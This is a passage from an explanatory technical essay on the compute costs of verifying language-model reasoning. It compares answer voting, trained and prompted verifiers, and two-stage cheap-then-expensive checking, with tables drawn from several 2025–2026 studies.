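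The calculation also assumes that both verifiers are equally accurate and that the constraints stay the same, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt both assumptions. It may be fairer to compare a cheap PRM with a cheap prompt, and the first column shows that a cheap prompt is hard to beat on price.

### Verify, or sample more answers?

Money spent on checking could instead pay for more attempts at the problem. The simplest way to use extra attempts is to take the most common final answer. Researchers call this self-consistency, but "answer voting" is clearer here because a verifier's self-consistency rate is something different.

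Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared answer voting with verification at equal computing cost. One model wrote *S* solutions and checked each of them *V* times, and the best-scoring solution won. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

*S*(1 + λ*V*).

With 32 checks per solution, each twice as long as the solution, checking four solutions costs as much as writing 260. Earlier comparisons had counted only the solutions. By that count, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched answer voting with a quarter as many solutions, but when Singhi and colleagues included the checks, it needed eight times as much computing:

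| Model | Problems | Computing needed to match voting | Largest gain over voting | Computing for that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA (science) | not reported | 2.5% | 256× |
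| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Verification eventually outperforms answer voting because voting stops improving. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, voting levelled off at around 128 solutions, after which only verification benefited from more compute. The gains from verification were larger on hard problems, up to 30% in relative terms, presumably because the most common answer is more often wrong there. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain because the tests used only 128 MATH problems and 64 science questions. The two gains for Llama 3.3 70B amount to about two problems each.

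The quality of the verifier also affects how much compute is needed. Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for checking matched the accuracy of the same model prompted to check, with up to 16 times less compute. For the fine-tuned version, the best number of solutions grew with the compute budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew with it to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, it should therefore be best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks on each. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and better verifiers should become worthwhile at smaller compute budgets.

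Montgomery and colleagues found that a cheap discriminative verifier can improve on answer voting at almost any budget, provided that it doesn't replace the vote. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem:

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One solution, no choice | 51.9% |
| Highest-scoring solution | 60.8% |
| Answer voting | 66.6% |
| Votes weighted by score | 68.8% |
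| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% |

Taking the highest-scoring solution did worse than ignoring the verifier, because 32 solutions often include a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. The last method guards against this. It scores an answer reached by *n* of the *N* solutions as their average score minus 0.5 × ln *N* / (*n* + 1). With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once with a score of 0.95 gets 0.08, while one that appears ten times with an average of 0.70 gets 0.54.

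They also tested Heimdall, a trained verifier with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. Checking 32 solutions once with Heimdall took 76 times as much computation as scoring them with the small verifier. Most of that gap comes from size, since Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters. The gap in elapsed time was far wider because a model has to write one token after another. Checking each of the 32 solutions twice with Heimdall took 3,424 seconds, compared with 1,434 seconds to write them and 1.66 seconds to score them with the small verifier.

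With two checks per solution, the discriminative methods were ahead for any time budget under 22.5 minutes, and Heimdall was ahead with larger budgets. The paper's headline lead of 15.3 points for the discriminative method is misleading because it comes from a budget of 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, that is just enough to write and check one solution with Heimdall, which leaves it nothing to choose from, while the discriminative method could write and score 16. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four solutions with Heimdall, the lead was 2.8 points.

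Both studies judge whole solutions to problems with short final answers. Sampling more answers can't replace verification for proofs, because they have no short answer to vote on. Sampling 100 more chains also doesn't help a supervisor check whether a particular line is sound.

### A cheap check first

Most steps are easy to judge, so a system can run a cheap check on every step and send only the doubtful ones to an expensive verifier. If the cheap check costs *x* per step, the expensive one costs *y*, and a share *s* of steps is doubtful, the average cost per step is *x* + *sy*.

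*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy uses two thresholds when the cheap verifier's confidence is calibrated. Suppose an expensive check costs 1 unit, a false acceptance does 20 units of harm and a false rejection does 5. If the cheap verifier gives a step probability *p* of being sound, accepting the step has an expected harm of 20(1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected harm of 5*p*. The system should therefore accept above 0.95, reject below 0.20, and run the expensive check in between.

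Confidence scores are often badly calibrated, so the algorithm adjusts its thresholds as it runs. It sends a small random share of the confident verdicts to the expensive check too. When that check finds a faulty step that the cheap verifier would have accepted, the algorithm raises the upper threshold. When it finds a faulty step that scored too low to be accepted, the algorithm lowers that threshold slightly. Over time, these adjustments keep the rate of false acceptances close to a chosen target, and adjustments to the lower threshold do the same for false rejections.

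They tested it on small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one move at a time, a prompted DeepSeek model gave each move a probability of being right, and the expensive check was a program with the solution:

| | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two stages, 1% error target | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two stages, 5% error target | 42.1% | 2.06 |
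| Two stages, 10% error target | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the system made 46% fewer expensive checks and solved almost as many puzzles. It also made 5.19 cheap checks per puzzle to avoid 2.45 expensive ones, so it saves money only if an expensive check costs more than about twice as much as a cheap one. The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the cheap verifier was confident less often. Accuracy on those problems was 60% with two expensive checks per problem and 63.5% with 2.8.

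The more resource-intensive check in these experiments had access to the right answer. A large language model used in its place would make mistakes, some of them shared with the lighter verifier, and the thresholds would then adjust to its verdicts instead of the truth.

Two trained verifiers put both stages in one model. *Dyve* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes a single token for a step that is clearly correct and up to 8,192 tokens for a doubtful one. It averaged 55.8 on *ProcessBench* and ran faster than the same base model when prompted, which averaged about 42. FlexiVe, from *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025), makes many short checks of the whole solution and reasons at length only if they disagree too much. It scored 80.8 with 128 short checks, compared with 86.3 for 64 long checks and no short ones.

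FlexiVe's short checks use 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than long ones. If a long check uses as many tokens as 30 short ones, 64 long checks are equivalent to 1,920 short ones. The two-stage version uses the equivalent of 128 short checks when the short checks agree and 608 when they don't, since it then adds 16 long checks. It therefore saves at least two-thirds of the tokens but scores 5.5 points lower. Part of that loss probably occurs when the short checks agree on a wrong verdict, because the long checks then don't run.

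None of these studies tests a small prompted model that passes doubtful steps to a larger prompted one, but the prices above can be used to estimate the possible saving. One-word checks of all 40 verdicts in a ten-step chain would cost under 3 cents. Sending a fifth of the verdicts to the larger model for five votes, with 500 tokens of reasoning per vote, would add about 13 cents. The total would be about 15 cents, compared with 63 cents for getting five such votes on every verdict. The first stage should use the probability of "yes" instead of the word itself, since verifiers that answer immediately can accept nearly everything. It should also send a few of its confident acceptances to the second stage so that the designer can estimate how many of them are wrong.
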